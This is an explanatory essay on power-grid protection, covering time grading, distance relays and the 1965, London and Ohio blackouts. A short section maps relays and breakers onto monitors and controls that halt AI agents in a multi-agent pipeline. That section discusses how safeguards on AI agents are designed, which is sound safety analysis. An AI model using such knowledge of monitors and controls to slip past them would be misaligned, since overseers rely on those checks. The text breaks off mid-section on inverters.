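# Time-Graded and Unit Protection: Two Routes to Selectivity, and Which Suits AI Safeguards

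## What must a protective scheme decide before it trips?

Power system protection is the branch of electrical engineering that deals with faults. A fault is an abnormal condition, usually a short circuit, that must be cut off before it does damage. Lightning, falling trees and worn insulation cause faults on every electricity network, even well-built ones. A protective scheme measures conditions on the network and disconnects the part with the fault. Ideally it disconnects only that part and leaves everyone else supplied, which engineers call selectivity.

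A scheme must therefore decide whether there is a fault, whether the fault lies in the part of the network it protects, and how long it can safely wait before tripping.

A current transformer, a coil around the conductor, produces a small copy of the current in the line. A relay measures this copy and decides whether there is a fault. If there is, the relay signals a circuit breaker, a switch strong enough to interrupt a very large current, to disconnect, or trip, that part of the network. NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, also counts the communication links and the substation's direct-current supply as parts of the protection system. If any of these fails, the breaker may not open even though the relay has correctly detected a fault.

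### Four sections in a row

In a simple example, a power station feeds a single line with four sections, each ending at a town. Breakers A, B, C and D stand at the starts of sections 1, 2, 3 and 4, so A is next to the power station and B is just past the first town. Each breaker has its own current transformer and relay. If each town draws 100 amperes, each relay measures the total current for the towns beyond it, so relay A normally measures 400 amperes, relay B 300, relay C 200 and relay D 100.

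Now a tree falls on section 4 and causes a short circuit that draws 2,000 amperes. The only path from the power station to the tree runs through A, B, C and D in turn, so all four relays measure at least 2,000 amperes and detect a fault. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* describes the same effect on a shorter chain, where a fault at the far end of an outgoing line starts both that line's relay and the next relay towards the source.

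The size of the current indicates only roughly where the fault is. A fault closer to the power station usually draws more current, because there is less line to impede it. But a short circuit in the last metre of section 3 draws practically the same current as one in the first metre of section 4.

Only breaker D should open for the fallen tree, so that the fourth town loses its supply and the other three keep theirs. Opening C would also stop the fault current, but the third town would lose its supply too, and opening A would black out all four. If the tree had fallen on section 2, relays A and B would have detected the fault, C and D would not, and B would have been the right breaker to open. The four readings together therefore locate the fault just beyond the last relay that detects it. But relay B has only its own reading, which can be much the same for a fault in section 2 as for one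 in section 4.

Engineers divide the network into protection zones, each the responsibility of a given relay. In the example, section 4 is relay D's zone. Schneider Electric's *Fundamentals of Protection Practice* recommends that neighbouring zones overlap so that no part of the network is unprotected. It adds that the position of the current transformer usually sets the edge of a zone. If there is room for current transformers on only one side of a breaker, there is a short gap between the breaker and the measuring point. A fault in that gap can trip the breaker and still draw current from the far end of the line if there is a source there too.

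Breakers stick and relays break, so every zone also needs backup protection, which acts if the device nearest the fault fails. If breaker D does not open, breaker C must. Relay C has already detected the fault, which made the fault harder to locate but is useful for backup. However, Schneider Electric notes that backup is necessarily slower than the main protection and disconnects more of the network.

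### Why speed matters

The most direct reason to trip quickly is to limit damage. The energy a fault releases is proportional to the square of the current and to the time it flows. A current of 2,000 amperes, twenty times what section 4 normally carries, heats the conductor 400 times as fast. Clearing the fault in a tenth of a second instead of one second cuts the energy by nine-tenths. According to Schneider Electric, the arc at a fault can burn through copper conductors within tens or hundreds of milliseconds. A heavy fault current can also damage equipment elsewhere on the path if it lasts more than a few seconds.

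A fault also affects customers on healthy lines. While it lasts, the voltage dips across the surrounding network, and equipment that cannot tolerate the dip shuts down. ABB adds that the dip and the surge in demand after a fault together raise the risk that the disturbance will spread into healthy parts of the network.

Large data centres have made this effect more visible. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) describes an incident in Virginia in which a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand suddenly disappeared. The incident caused no significant operating problems, but the grid had not previously lost so much demand at once in response to a fault. Utility Dive, citing NERC, reported that a transmission fault in the eastern grid in February 2025 led to a larger drop, of 1,800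 megawatts.

On high-voltage networks, the most serious danger is loss of stability. Generators on a network turn in step. During a nearby fault, a generator cannot deliver its full power, but its turbine keeps driving it, so it speeds up. If the fault lasts too long, the generator falls out of step with the rest, and further disconnections follow. The more power the network carries, the less time there is to clear a fault before this happens.

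### Missed trips and needless trips

All of this argues for relays that trip readily, and there would be little more to say if tripping were harmless. It isn't. A relay can fail to trip, or trip too late, when there is a fault in its zone. It can also trip when there is no fault, or when the fault is in someone else's zone. Dependability is the likelihood that protection trips when it should, and security is the likelihood that it does not trip when it should not. (Security in this sense has nothing to do with attackers.)

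Dependability and security conflict. Suppose relay D normally measures 100 amperes, and a dry branch touching the line might draw only another 50. With a threshold of 120 amperes, the relay would detect the branch, but it would also trip on a cold evening when the town turned up its heating and drew 130. A threshold of 300 amperes would prevent that needless trip, but the relay would miss the branch, which would keep burning. The relay manufacturer SEL (2007) states, "Maximum dependability with maximum security is not possible."

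*Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) describes this pattern at electricity companies. After a missed trip, the company makes its relays more sensitive. Several years may pass without incident, but when a relay then trips needlessly, the company is tempted to undo the change.

The November 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario followed the first half of this pattern (Federal Power Commission, 1965). In 1956 a breaker failed to open for a fault on a line from the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant on the Niagara River, and the plant lost all its generation. In 1963 the utility, Ontario Hydro, broadened the reach of the backup relays on the five lines running north from the plant. It set the relay that later started the blackout to operate at about 375 megawatts, well below what the line could carry, because the relay had to detect faults beyond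 the next switching point. At the time the lines carried much less than 375 megawatts.

By November 1965 one of the lines was carrying 356 megawatts on average. At 5:16 p.m. on 9 November an ordinary fluctuation raised the flow to the relay's setting, and the relay opened the breaker even though there was no fault. The operating staff did not know the setting was so low.

Customers in Toronto kept drawing power, so the load of the lost line moved to the other four. If it divided evenly, each took on another 89 megawatts, enough to push any line already carrying more than 286 megawatts past a setting of 375 megawatts. All four tripped within about two and a half seconds. Some 1,500 megawatts that had been serving the Toronto area then reversed and surged into New York State, where the main transmission network broke apart within seconds. The blackout covered 80,000 square miles and affected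 about 30 million people.

Either a needless trip or a failure to trip can be the worse error, depending heavily on how much extra load the rest of the system can carry. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), which covers the western grid of North America, records 1,223 protection system operations in the last quarter of 2025 and 53 misoperations, a rate of 4.3 per cent. Six of the 53 were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault. WECC regards these as more severe than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the system longer and more distant protection has to clear it. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from another regional reliability body, describes a 2024 case in which protection failed to trip a generator during a fault and put the machine at risk. A network with spare capacity can usually absorb the needless loss of one line,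 but in 1965 the remaining lines were loaded too close to their relay settings to do so.

Engineers can shift the balance between missed faults and needless trips by using several relays and choosing how many must agree. The results below assume that each relay misses 1 per cent of the faults it should clear and trips needlessly on 1 per cent of the occasions that might provoke it, and that the relays err independently.

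| Arrangement | Missed trips | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Schneider Electric reports that engineers have long required two protection systems to agree before disconnecting a busbar, the common conductor where many lines meet, because losing a busbar can black out a wide area. On other important circuits, they let either of two systems trip the circuit alone, and arrangements with three systems are rare.

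The three-relay row appears to avoid the trade-off only if the relays fail independently. Incorrect settings caused 17 of the 53 misoperations in the WECC figures, more than any other cause, and three relays with the same wrong setting will all make the same mistake.

Pond and colleagues are more hopeful than SEL, arguing that modern relays and communication links can improve dependability and security together. Moving the threshold of a single measurement reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Adding a second measurement, such as a voltage reading or a signal from the other end of the line, can reduce both, which helps reconcile the two positions. Some of the remedies that Pond and colleagues propose still involve a trade-off. For example, delaying a relay's most sensitive elements by five to seven cycles of the alternating current, or roughly a tenth of a second at 60 hertz,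 makes needless trips less likely, but faults that only those elements can detect take slightly longer to clear.

The two general routes to selectivity also rely on more time or more measurement. Time grading gives relays longer delays the closer they are to the source, so that the one nearest the fault trips first. Unit protection measures at the edges of a section to determine whether the fault lies inside it, and trips at once if it does. Schneider Electric describes time grading as the usual choice for local distribution circuits, which can tolerate slower clearance, and unit protection as normal practice for generating plant and the highest-voltage lines.

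### The same decision among AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. It may run code, search files, send messages or pass its results to other agents. When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a mistake can spread from one to the next. An electrical fault corresponds to a faulty output or harmful action that can spread this way.

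A monitor, which may be a set of rules, a second model or a person, examines what an agent does and raises an alert. A control then halts the agent, withholds its output or withdraws one of its permissions. The monitor corresponds to the relay, and the control's action to the trip. Unlike a breaker, which is either open or closed, a control can act partially, for example by removing an agent's access to email while letting it continue its other work.

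Suppose four agents work in a row. The first collects sales figures, the second analyses them, the third writes a report and the fourth sends it to customers. A monitor finds a false figure in an outgoing message. Any of the four may have introduced it, because an error by one agent can appear in the output of every agent after it. A power line has the same problem in the opposite direction, since a fault at the far end shows up at every relay before it. In both cases, the alarm alone is not enough to locate the fault.

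Suppose the fourth agent has thousands of messages waiting to send. If the safeguard waits while someone traces the error, customers receive the false figure. If it halts only the fourth agent, the messages stop, but the agent that made the error may still be supplying the same figure to others. Halting all four is quick and probably stops the error at its source, but it also stops their sound work. Time grading needs a delay that the safeguard may not have time for, and unit protection needs measurements around a known section, which may not be in place. What should a safeguard do when it must act now and knows only roughly where the problem is?

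## How does deliberate delay pick out the right breaker?

A relay's own reading does not identify which section a fault is in, so time grading adds a timer to each relay. Every relay that detects the fault starts timing at the same moment. The one farthest from the power station has the shortest delay, so it trips first. This stops the fault current, and the other relays reset before their delays run out.

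In the simplest version, definite-time grading, each relay has a fixed delay. The timer starts when the current exceeds the relay's threshold, and the delay is the same however large the current is. Engineers set the delays starting from the far end of the line, because each one depends on the one before. In the four-section example, relay D has no other relay beyond it, so it needs only enough delay for any other equipment it must wait for. Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults* gives the last relay just enough delay for a fuse further down the line to blow first. Relay C then gets relay D's delay plus a grading margin, and the same rule sets each relay's delay back to the power station.

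### How long the margin must be

The margin must give breaker D time to interrupt the current before relay C signals its own breaker to open. If the margin is too short, both breakers open and the third town loses its supply unnecessarily, but a longer margin than needed prolongs faults nearer the power station. ABB adds up the margin for two modern digital relays, relabelled C and D here, as follows.

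| Part of the margin | Time | What it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Timing tolerance, twice 25 ms | 50 ms | Relay D may run 25 ms late while relay C runs 25 ms early |
| Breaker operation | 50 ms | Breaker D needs time to open and interrupt the current |
| Retardation | 30 ms | Relay C cannot cancel its trip in the last 30 ms of its delay |
| Safety margin | 20 ms | Heavy current can distort the current transformer's signal and delay a relay |
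| Total | 150 ms | |

Retardation is the least obvious of these. If the fault disappears while relay C is still timing, the relay normally resets. But if the fault disappears just before the delay runs out, the relay trips anyway. To prevent the trip, the current must stop at least 30 milliseconds before the delay ends.

The safety margin is about one cycle of 50-hertz alternating current. Distortion in the current transformers could in theory delay a relay by much longer, but ABB considers one cycle enough because neighbouring transformers usually distort over the same range of fault currents, which delays both relays about equally. Engineers may need a longer margin where the transformers differ a lot.

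Many networks use more than 150 milliseconds. In older relays with moving parts, the mechanism keeps moving briefly after the current stops. GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Overcurrent Relays*, an older textbook chapter, allows 200 to 300 milliseconds for this overtravel and the safety margin together, then adds the breaker's operating time. ABB itself calculates 360 milliseconds for inverse-time relays, whose delay shortens as the current rises. With these relays, an error in measuring the current also causes a timing error.

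### The four sections with delays

Suppose relay D has a delay of 0.1 seconds and engineers use the more cautious margin of 0.36 seconds throughout. Relay C then has a delay of 0.46 seconds, relay B 0.82 seconds and relay A 1.18 seconds.

When the tree falls on section 4, all four relays start timing. After 0.1 seconds relay D signals its breaker to open, and about 0.05 seconds later the fault current stops. The other three relays reset, and only the fourth town loses its supply. If breaker D sticks, the current keeps flowing and relay C trips at 0.46 seconds, so the third town loses its supply too. If breaker C also fails, relay B trips at 0.82 seconds. The scheme provides backup without extra equipment.

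Suppose the tree falls on section 1 instead. Only relay A detects the fault, because no fault current flows past the first town. Relay A still waits the full 1.18 seconds, even though no other relay is going to trip, because its reading could also come from a fault further along.

The main drawback of definite-time grading is that the faults nearest the source take longest to clear, and they usually draw the most current. If the fault on section 1 draws 6,000 amperes, three times as much as the one on section 4, it heats the conductor nine times as fast. It also lasts about eight times as long, 1.23 seconds against 0.15 including the breaker's operating time. The conductor therefore absorbs roughly 74 times as much energy. Cutting the margin to 150 milliseconds would reduce relay A's delay to 0.55 seconds, still more than five times relay D's.

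### Letting the current shorten the delay

Current thresholds cannot always replace delays, even though nearby faults draw more current. Each relay would need a threshold that only faults in its own section can exceed. Schneider Electric gives the example of a 200-metre cable at 11,000 volts. A fault at the far end draws 8,800 amperes, so that would be the threshold. But a fault a few metres further on, beyond the next breaker, changes the current by only about 0.1 per cent, too little to distinguish. And when the supply is at its weakest, even a fault at the near end draws no more than 6,800 amperes, so the relay would not protect any of the cable.

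The idea works much better across a transformer, which impedes current far more than a short cable does. In the same example, a fault just before the transformer draws at least 5,250 amperes and one just after it draws about 2,200, so a threshold of 2,860 amperes separates the two comfortably.

Inverse-time relays combine current with delay. The commonest curve, which ABB calls normal inverse, gives the delay t in seconds as

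t = k × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

where I is the measured current, Is is the threshold and k is a multiplier that engineers adjust to make the whole curve slower or faster. With k = 0.2, the delay is about 1.0 second at four times the threshold and 0.59 seconds at ten times.

Suppose relay A has this curve and a threshold of 600 amperes, safely above its normal load of 400. A fault just past breaker B draws 2,400 amperes, four times the threshold, and relay A waits 1.0 second before tripping. Relay B must therefore trip within 0.64 seconds to leave a margin of 0.36 seconds. A fault just past breaker A draws 6,000 amperes, ten times the threshold, and relay A trips after 0.59 seconds. With a fixed delay long enough for the first fault, relay A would have waited 1.0 second for the second fault too.

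The gain depends on the difference between 2,400 and 6,000 amperes. If section 1 were so short that a fault drew 2,400 amperes at either end, relay A would wait 1.0 second wherever the fault was, so the curve would provide no gain.

With a steeper curve, the same difference in current produces a larger difference in delay. The standards that ABB cites also define a very inverse and an extremely inverse curve. The table gives their delays, with k chosen so that each delay is 1.0 second at four times the threshold.

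| Current, as a multiple of the threshold | Normal inverse | Very inverse | Extremely inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 s | 3.0 s | 5.0 s |
| 4 | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 10 | 0.59 s | 0.33 s | 0.15 s |

Schneider Electric recommends the extremely inverse curve for lines that supply refrigerators, pumps and water heaters. After a power cut these all start at once, and the long delay at low multiples gives the surge time to pass.

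The steepness also explains the 360-millisecond margin. In ABB's example, the relay nearest the fault should trip after 1,000 milliseconds. Its timing may be out by 6 per cent, and a 3 per cent error in measuring the current adds another 2 per cent, so it may take 1,080 milliseconds. The next relay back operates closer to its own threshold, where the errors are larger, and may trip 14 per cent early. To keep it from tripping before 1,080 milliseconds, engineers must give it a nominal delay of 1,080 divided by 0.86, or about 1,256 milliseconds. ABB rounds the difference between the two nominal delays to 260 milliseconds, compared with the 50 allowed for timing tolerance in the definite-time calculation. The breaker, retardation and safety margin add the same 100 milliseconds as before, which brings the total to 360. Because the errors are percentages, slower relays need an even longer margin.

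Many relays also have an instantaneous element, which trips at once if the current is too high to have come from a fault in another section. In the example, no fault beyond breaker B draws more than 2,400 amperes. With the 30 per cent allowance that Schneider Electric uses in its transformer example, relay A could trip without delay above 3,120 amperes. Faults near the far end of section 1 draw less than that, so relay A would still trip only after its delay.

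### Where the order breaks down

Time grading needs no communication between relays. Each relay works from its own current transformer and timer, so a broken communication cable between substations cannot disable the scheme. GE Vernova describes overcurrent relays, the kind used here, as the simplest and cheapest protection for a line, but also the hardest to apply and the quickest to need readjustment when the network changes.

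The delays also add up. With a first delay of 0.1 seconds and a margin of 0.36 seconds, the tenth relay in a row would wait 3.34 seconds, which is far too long for a transmission network. *Statement by the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2004), from the British energy regulator Ofgem, gives 0.2 seconds as the typical time for disconnecting faulty transmission equipment and warns of extreme consequences if it takes longer. Even relay C, one step from the end of the line, would be too slow. Interlocking, in which one relay signals another to hold back, can shorten the wait, and distance protection can avoid some of it by estimating how far away the fault is.

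Time grading also depends on fault current always arriving from the same direction. Suppose the fourth town in the example builds its own power station, large enough to supply several towns, and a tree then falls on section 1. Current now flows into the fault from both ends, and the current from the new station passes through D, C and B. Breaker B is the right one to open on that side, because the towns beyond it could then keep their supply. But relay D has the shortest delay and trips first, which cuts the second and third towns off from the new station. When breaker A opens a second later, they have no supply.

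Directional relays, which trip only for current flowing one way, solve the problem for a simple loop with one source. Engineers grade them once clockwise and once anticlockwise. GE Vernova notes that with generators at several points around the loop, it is no longer clear which relay to set first. Where loops share lines, engineers must grade the relays by trial and error, and some networks can be graded only if certain breakers normally stay open. A group of AI agents that pass results back and forth poses the same difficulty, because no agent comes last.

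*Case Study* (Thomas, Burich and colleagues, 2015) describes a network in an American city centre where three parallel circuits ran from a source substation to a second substation, and three more to a third. A tie between the second and third substations closed the loop. When a fault occurred on one circuit, only the breakers at its two ends should have opened, and no customer would have lost power. Instead, the relays at the source opened all three circuits to the second substation and another relay opened the tie, so all of the second substation's customers lost power. The healthy circuits had also carried fault current, in amounts that varied sharply with the fault's position. The utility, American Electric Power, responded by installing fibre-optic links so that relays at both ends of a circuit could exchange signals.

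Settings go out of date even on a line without loops. In *Mitigating the Impact of Distributed Generations on Relay Coordination*, Ansari and Ansari (2021) simulated a small network whose relays needed gaps of 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. Adding a local generator changed the fault currents and therefore the inverse-time delays, leaving a gap of 0.28 seconds between one pair of relays and 0.7 seconds between another. The shorter gap leaves less room for error, although it is still well above ABB's 150 milliseconds and would not in itself make the wrong breaker open. The longer gap makes backup slower.

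The problem is greater in a microgrid, a local network that can disconnect from the main grid and run on its own. Its fault currents are much smaller when it runs alone, so inverse-time relays set for the main grid respond slowly or not at all. Mohamed, Kundur and Khalaf (2023), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Adaptive Protection in the Smart Grid*, propose a central computer that signals relays to change their settings after a major change in the network. They try to keep these messages rare, because communication can fail, be delayed or be attacked. Their scheme would keep the settings up to date, but the relays would lose some of the independence that makes time grading attractive.

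### A wrong threshold in London

Time-delayed relays still serve on transmission networks as backup behind faster protection. One of them caused the London blackout of 28 August 2003.

That evening the control room of the National Grid Company, which ran the transmission network, received an alarm from Hurst substation. The alarm was for low oil in a reactor, a device that limits voltage, but its label was ambiguous and staff thought it concerned a transformer. They began switching the transformer out of service. Partway through, the substations at Hurst and New Cross depended on a single circuit from Wimbledon, and the current in it rose to 1,460 amperes. The circuit could carry 4,450 amperes, but its backup relay tripped as if the load were a fault.

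The network lost 724 megawatts of demand, about a fifth of London's total at the time. Timms (2003), then the energy minister, told Parliament that some 410,000 customers had lost supply; Ofgem later put the figure at 476,000. Control engineers restored supplies to the transmission system within 37 minutes, but trains and the Underground were disrupted for longer.

The relay should have had a threshold of 5,100 amperes. The current transformer divided the line current by 1,200, so at that threshold the relay would receive 4.25 amperes, or 0.85 times the rating of a 5-ampere relay. But the contractor had fitted a 1-ampere relay, for which a setting of 0.85 meant a threshold of only 1,020 amperes in the line. Engineers enter the setting as a multiple of the relay's rating, and 0.85 was valid for either relay, so entering it did not reveal the mistake.

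PB Power's *Report on Support Investigations into Recent Blackouts in London and West Midlands* (2004), which Ofgem commissioned, traces how the error went undetected. The contractor's test record listed a 1-ampere relay, while National Grid's settings sheet listed a 5-ampere one. National Grid's test procedure required a check of the relay's rating, but the contractor used a different procedure. Less than three months before the circuit returned to service in May 2001, National Grid had spotted the same mistake in a relay proposed for the other end of the circuit. For two years after its return to service, the circuit never carried more than about 714 amperes, which was too little to trip the relay.

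The delay worked as intended in the blackout, though the blackout can be an easy example to cite against slow backup protection. PB Power calculated that the relay waited about six seconds before tripping. A longer delay would have helped only if it had outlasted the switching work, which normally took around ten minutes, and no relay could let a real fault continue for that long. A better order of tripping would not have helped either, because there was no fault to locate. The correct relay would not have started its timer at 1,460 amperes.

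Eight days later a second blackout cut off about 201,000 customers near Birmingham. Engineers had unintentionally left a function with no time delay active in a new relay, and it tripped a transformer that was carrying an acceptable load. The remaining transformer then overloaded and tripped correctly. The London relay did have a delay, but its threshold, like the Birmingham function's, was too low for the load its circuit might have to carry.

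Testing that a relay trips at its chosen setting may not reveal that the setting, or the relay, is wrong for the circuit. PB Power therefore recommended that engineers also confirm, before new protection enters service, that the circuit can carry its full emergency load without any relay tripping.

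## What can a relay do with an approximate location?

The relays described so far measure only current, which is a poor guide to where a fault is. Distance protection also measures voltage and divides it by the current to estimate how far away the fault is. Along most of a line, the estimate is accurate enough to show that the fault is on that line, so the relay can trip at once. It waits only when the fault might be on another line. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes distance relays as the most common protective devices for transmission lines.

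### How voltage and current give a distance

A line impedes current, and its impedance, measured in ohms, grows in proportion to its length. Suppose a 100-kilometre line has an impedance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre, or 40 ohms in all. A short circuit with no resistance of its own brings the voltage at the fault down to zero. The voltage at the relay is then just enough to drive the current through the stretch of line in between, so

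distance = V / (I × z)

where V is the voltage at the relay, I is the current and z is the impedance per kilometre. If the relay measures 48,000 volts and 2,000 amperes, the impedance is 24 ohms and the fault is 60 kilometres away.

When fewer power stations are running, the same fault might draw only 1,500 amperes. The voltage at the relay then falls to 36,000 volts, and the ratio is still 24 ohms. According to ABB, the advantage of measuring impedance is that the relay's reach stays the same when the supply becomes stronger or weaker.

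The estimate has several sources of error. The current and voltage transformers are slightly inaccurate, and engineers know the line's impedance only approximately. An arc or a tree adds resistance, which can make the fault appear further away. If current also flows into the fault from the other end of the line, it raises the voltage across that resistance and makes the error larger. When a fault connects the line to earth, the current returns partly through the ground. The relay corrects for this with a fixed factor that suits some faults better than others.

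Short lines are harder to protect this way, especially when the supply is weak. Suppose the network behind the relay has an impedance of 20 ohms. On the 100-kilometre line, the relay measures 67 per cent of normal voltage for a fault at the far end and 62 per cent for one at 80 kilometres. On a line of the same construction only 2.5 kilometres long, it measures 4.8 per cent for a fault at the far end and 3.8 per cent for one 80 per cent of the way along, so a measuring error of one per cent of normal voltage would be enough to confuse the two. ABB warns that in such cases a relay may trip for a fault beyond the end of its zone.

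### Three zones

Suppose that these errors together can make the estimate up to 10 per cent too long or too short. For a fault at 60 kilometres, the relay's estimate lies between 54 and 66 kilometres. Even if the estimate is 66 kilometres, the fault can be at most about 73 kilometres away, which is still on the line, so the relay can trip at once.

For a fault at 95 kilometres, the relay might estimate 95. But the same estimate could come from a fault anywhere between 86 and 106 kilometres away, and the line ends at 100. If the fault is at 103 kilometres, it is on the next line, and that line's relay should clear it. Tripping at once could disconnect a healthy line, so the first relay has to wait.

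With an error of at most 10 per cent, the relay could safely trip at once on any estimate below 90 kilometres. Engineers usually leave a wider margin. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force gives 80 per cent of the line as the reach of zone 1, the part in which the relay trips without delay. In the example, zone 1 reaches 80 kilometres, so the relay would trip at once for a fault on the next line only if its estimate were at least 20 per cent too low.

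Zone 2 covers the rest of the line. It must reach at least 110 kilometres to include a fault at 100 kilometres that appears 10 per cent too far away, and engineers might choose 120. ABB delays zone 2 by one grading margin because it extends into the next line.

Zone 3 backs up the next line. If the next line is also 100 kilometres long, zone 3 must reach 220 kilometres to reliably cover a fault at that line's far end. The task force gives a typical zone 3 delay of one to two seconds. The table uses the shorter of ABB's grading margins for zone 2.

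| Zone | Reach | Added delay | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 km | None | Faults that are certainly on the line |
| 2 | 120 km | 0.15 s | Faults near the far end, or just beyond it |
| 3 | 220 km | 1 s | Backup for the next line |

A second relay at the other end of the line measures the distance to the fault from that end. The fault at 95 kilometres is only 5 kilometres from the second relay, so that relay trips immediately. The first relay trips 0.15 seconds later, and until then current still flows into the fault from its side. For a fault in the middle 60 kilometres, both relays trip immediately. For a fault within 20 kilometres of either end, only the farther relay is delayed, and a signal between the two ends can shorten that delay.

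These delays need not add up along a chain of lines, as they do in simple time grading. Every relay on a chain of ten such lines could have the same three delays. In ABB's example, a ring-shaped regional network, zones 1 and 2 clear every fault on the ring in less than 0.2 seconds. Some of ABB's relays also have a fourth zone that reaches backwards, mainly as backup for the transformers behind them.

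The arrangement works less well when the next line is short. If that line is only 20 kilometres long, its relay's zone 1 covers the first 16 kilometres and ends 116 kilometres from the first relay. A fault at 118 kilometres is in zone 2 of both relays, so both wait 0.15 seconds and trip together, which takes the healthy first line out of service. Engineers cannot shorten the first relay's zone 2 below 110 kilometres without risking a gap on its own line, so they have to give that zone a longer delay.

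### When a heavy load resembles a fault

A relay can divide voltage by current whether or not there is a fault. Suppose the example line operates at 345,000 volts, which is about 199,000 volts between each conductor and earth. With a load of 1,000 amperes, the ratio is about 199 ohms. Zone 3 reaches 220 kilometres, or 88 ohms, so the load is well outside it.

If the voltage drops to 85 per cent of normal, a current of about 1,900 amperes brings the ratio down to 88 ohms. A busy line of this kind might well carry that much, so to tell loads from faults, relays also measure how far the current lags behind the voltage. Both rise and fall many times a second, and in a short circuit on a long line the current lags by about 80 degrees, out of 360 in a full cycle, which is much more than with an ordinary load.

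The mho relay, a common type of distance relay, has its full reach only when the current lags the voltage by the line's own angle, which here is 80 degrees. At other angles, its reach is the full reach multiplied by the cosine of the difference. For a load that lags by 30 degrees, the difference is 50 degrees, so zone 3's reach falls from 88 ohms to about 57. At 85 per cent voltage, the load current must then reach about 3,000 amperes to trip zone 3. Zone 1 has a much shorter reach and would not trip below about 8,200 amperes.

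A network can lose some of this protection when lines are overloaded and the voltage is low, because the current may then lag further and make the load look more like a fault. The backup relay that started the 1965 blackout shows the same general danger. Its setting had to cover distant faults, so it also covered a load that the line could carry.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, three 345-kilovolt lines belonging to FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, tripped on real faults after touching trees. The power moved to other lines, and many of the smaller lines in the area then failed under the extra load.

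At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay tripped the Sammis–Star line, the last 345-kilovolt route into northern Ohio from the south-east of the state. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that there was no fault on the network at the time. The relay operated as its designers intended, because the line was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage, which brought the ratio of voltage to current within the relay's reach. The line's reactive power flow, which goes with a lagging current, was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day.

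In less than five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays with similar settings.

| Time | Line | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16:08:59 | Galion–Ohio Central–Muskingum | A zone 3 relay tripped one end; there was also a fault to earth |
| 16:09:06 | East Lima–Fostoria Central | A zone 3 relay tripped with the voltage at 80 per cent |
| 16:10:36 | Three lines in Michigan | The routes carrying power east towards Detroit were cut |
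| 16:10:38 | Perry–Ashtabula | The last 345-kilovolt link from northern Ohio to Pennsylvania opened |

The delay in zone 3 did not prevent these trips, because an overload usually gets worse when other relays trip. Several zone 2 relays in Michigan had no deliberate delay. Their owners had set them to reach far beyond the ends of their lines, as backup in case a distant breaker failed. In the task force's simulation, the two Ohio lines in the table were overloaded before they tripped, but the lines into eastern Michigan from the west and north were still within their ratings.

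By 16:13 the network had lost more than 508 generating units. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people.

The task force concluded that the zone 2 and zone 3 trips greatly expanded the blackout and sped up its spread, though they did not cause it. Without them, the overloaded conductors might have kept heating and sagging for 20 to 30 minutes before touching something. The Dale–West Canton line, for example, carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. The network would probably have stayed stable in the meantime. A delay of 15 minutes to an hour might have given operators time to recognise the problem and disconnect some customers in Ohio.

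It is uncertain whether the operators would have used the time. FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed at 14:14, and according to NERC's own investigation, more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the failure. Automatic equipment that disconnects customers when the voltage falls would have depended less on the control room. The task force's modelling suggested that such equipment might have prevented the later overloads, but north-eastern Ohio had none.

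NERC concluded that all the causes of the blackout occurred before the Sammis–Star line tripped. It judged that the installed protection and controls could hardly have stopped the cascade after that, and it listed zone 3 relays among the deficiencies that needed further study. This is compatible with the task force's view, because the extra time would have required different relay settings.

### The loading rule

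Many regions had already stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kilovolts and above. In February 2004 NERC told the owners of all such lines to review their zone 3 settings. The task force wanted the review to also cover both important lines at 115 and 138 kilovolts and zone 2 relays set to operate like zone 3.

NERC's board approved a permanent standard, *PRC-023-1*, on 12 February 2008, four and a half years after the blackout. It requires relay settings that do not limit how much load a line can carry but still protect against all faults. Owners can choose among thirteen criteria for each end of a line. Under the first, the relay must not trip at or below 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal rating, which is normally the rating for about four hours of use. Engineers check this at 85 per cent of normal voltage, with the current lagging by 30 degrees.

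Suppose the example line is rated at 2,200 amperes. The relay must then not trip at or below 3,300 amperes, but its zone 3 trips at about 3,000. To meet this requirement, engineers would have to shorten zone 3 from 220 kilometres to just under 200. The relay might then miss a fault at the far end of the next line if its distance estimate is 10 per cent too long, so they would need another backup for that stretch.

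The result also depends on using the right rating. FirstEnergy rated Sammis–Star at about 2,200 amperes, while its neighbours and the regional coordinators used an emergency rating of about 1,800. With the lower figure, the limit would be 2,700 amperes and the example relay would pass without change.

The test voltage does not cover the worst conditions of 2003 either. The voltage on the East Lima–Fostoria Central line was 80 per cent, and at that level a relay set exactly at the limit would trip at about 141 per cent of the line's rating. Even so, the rule leaves far more room for emergency loads than a setting below the line's rating would.

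### Solar, wind and batteries

Distance relays also depend on what kind of source supplies the fault current. Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the network through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. An inverter limits its current to protect its components. *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid*, a research review by Slane and Mate (2026), gives an inverter's fault current as about twice its rated current, compared with five times or more for a conventional generator.

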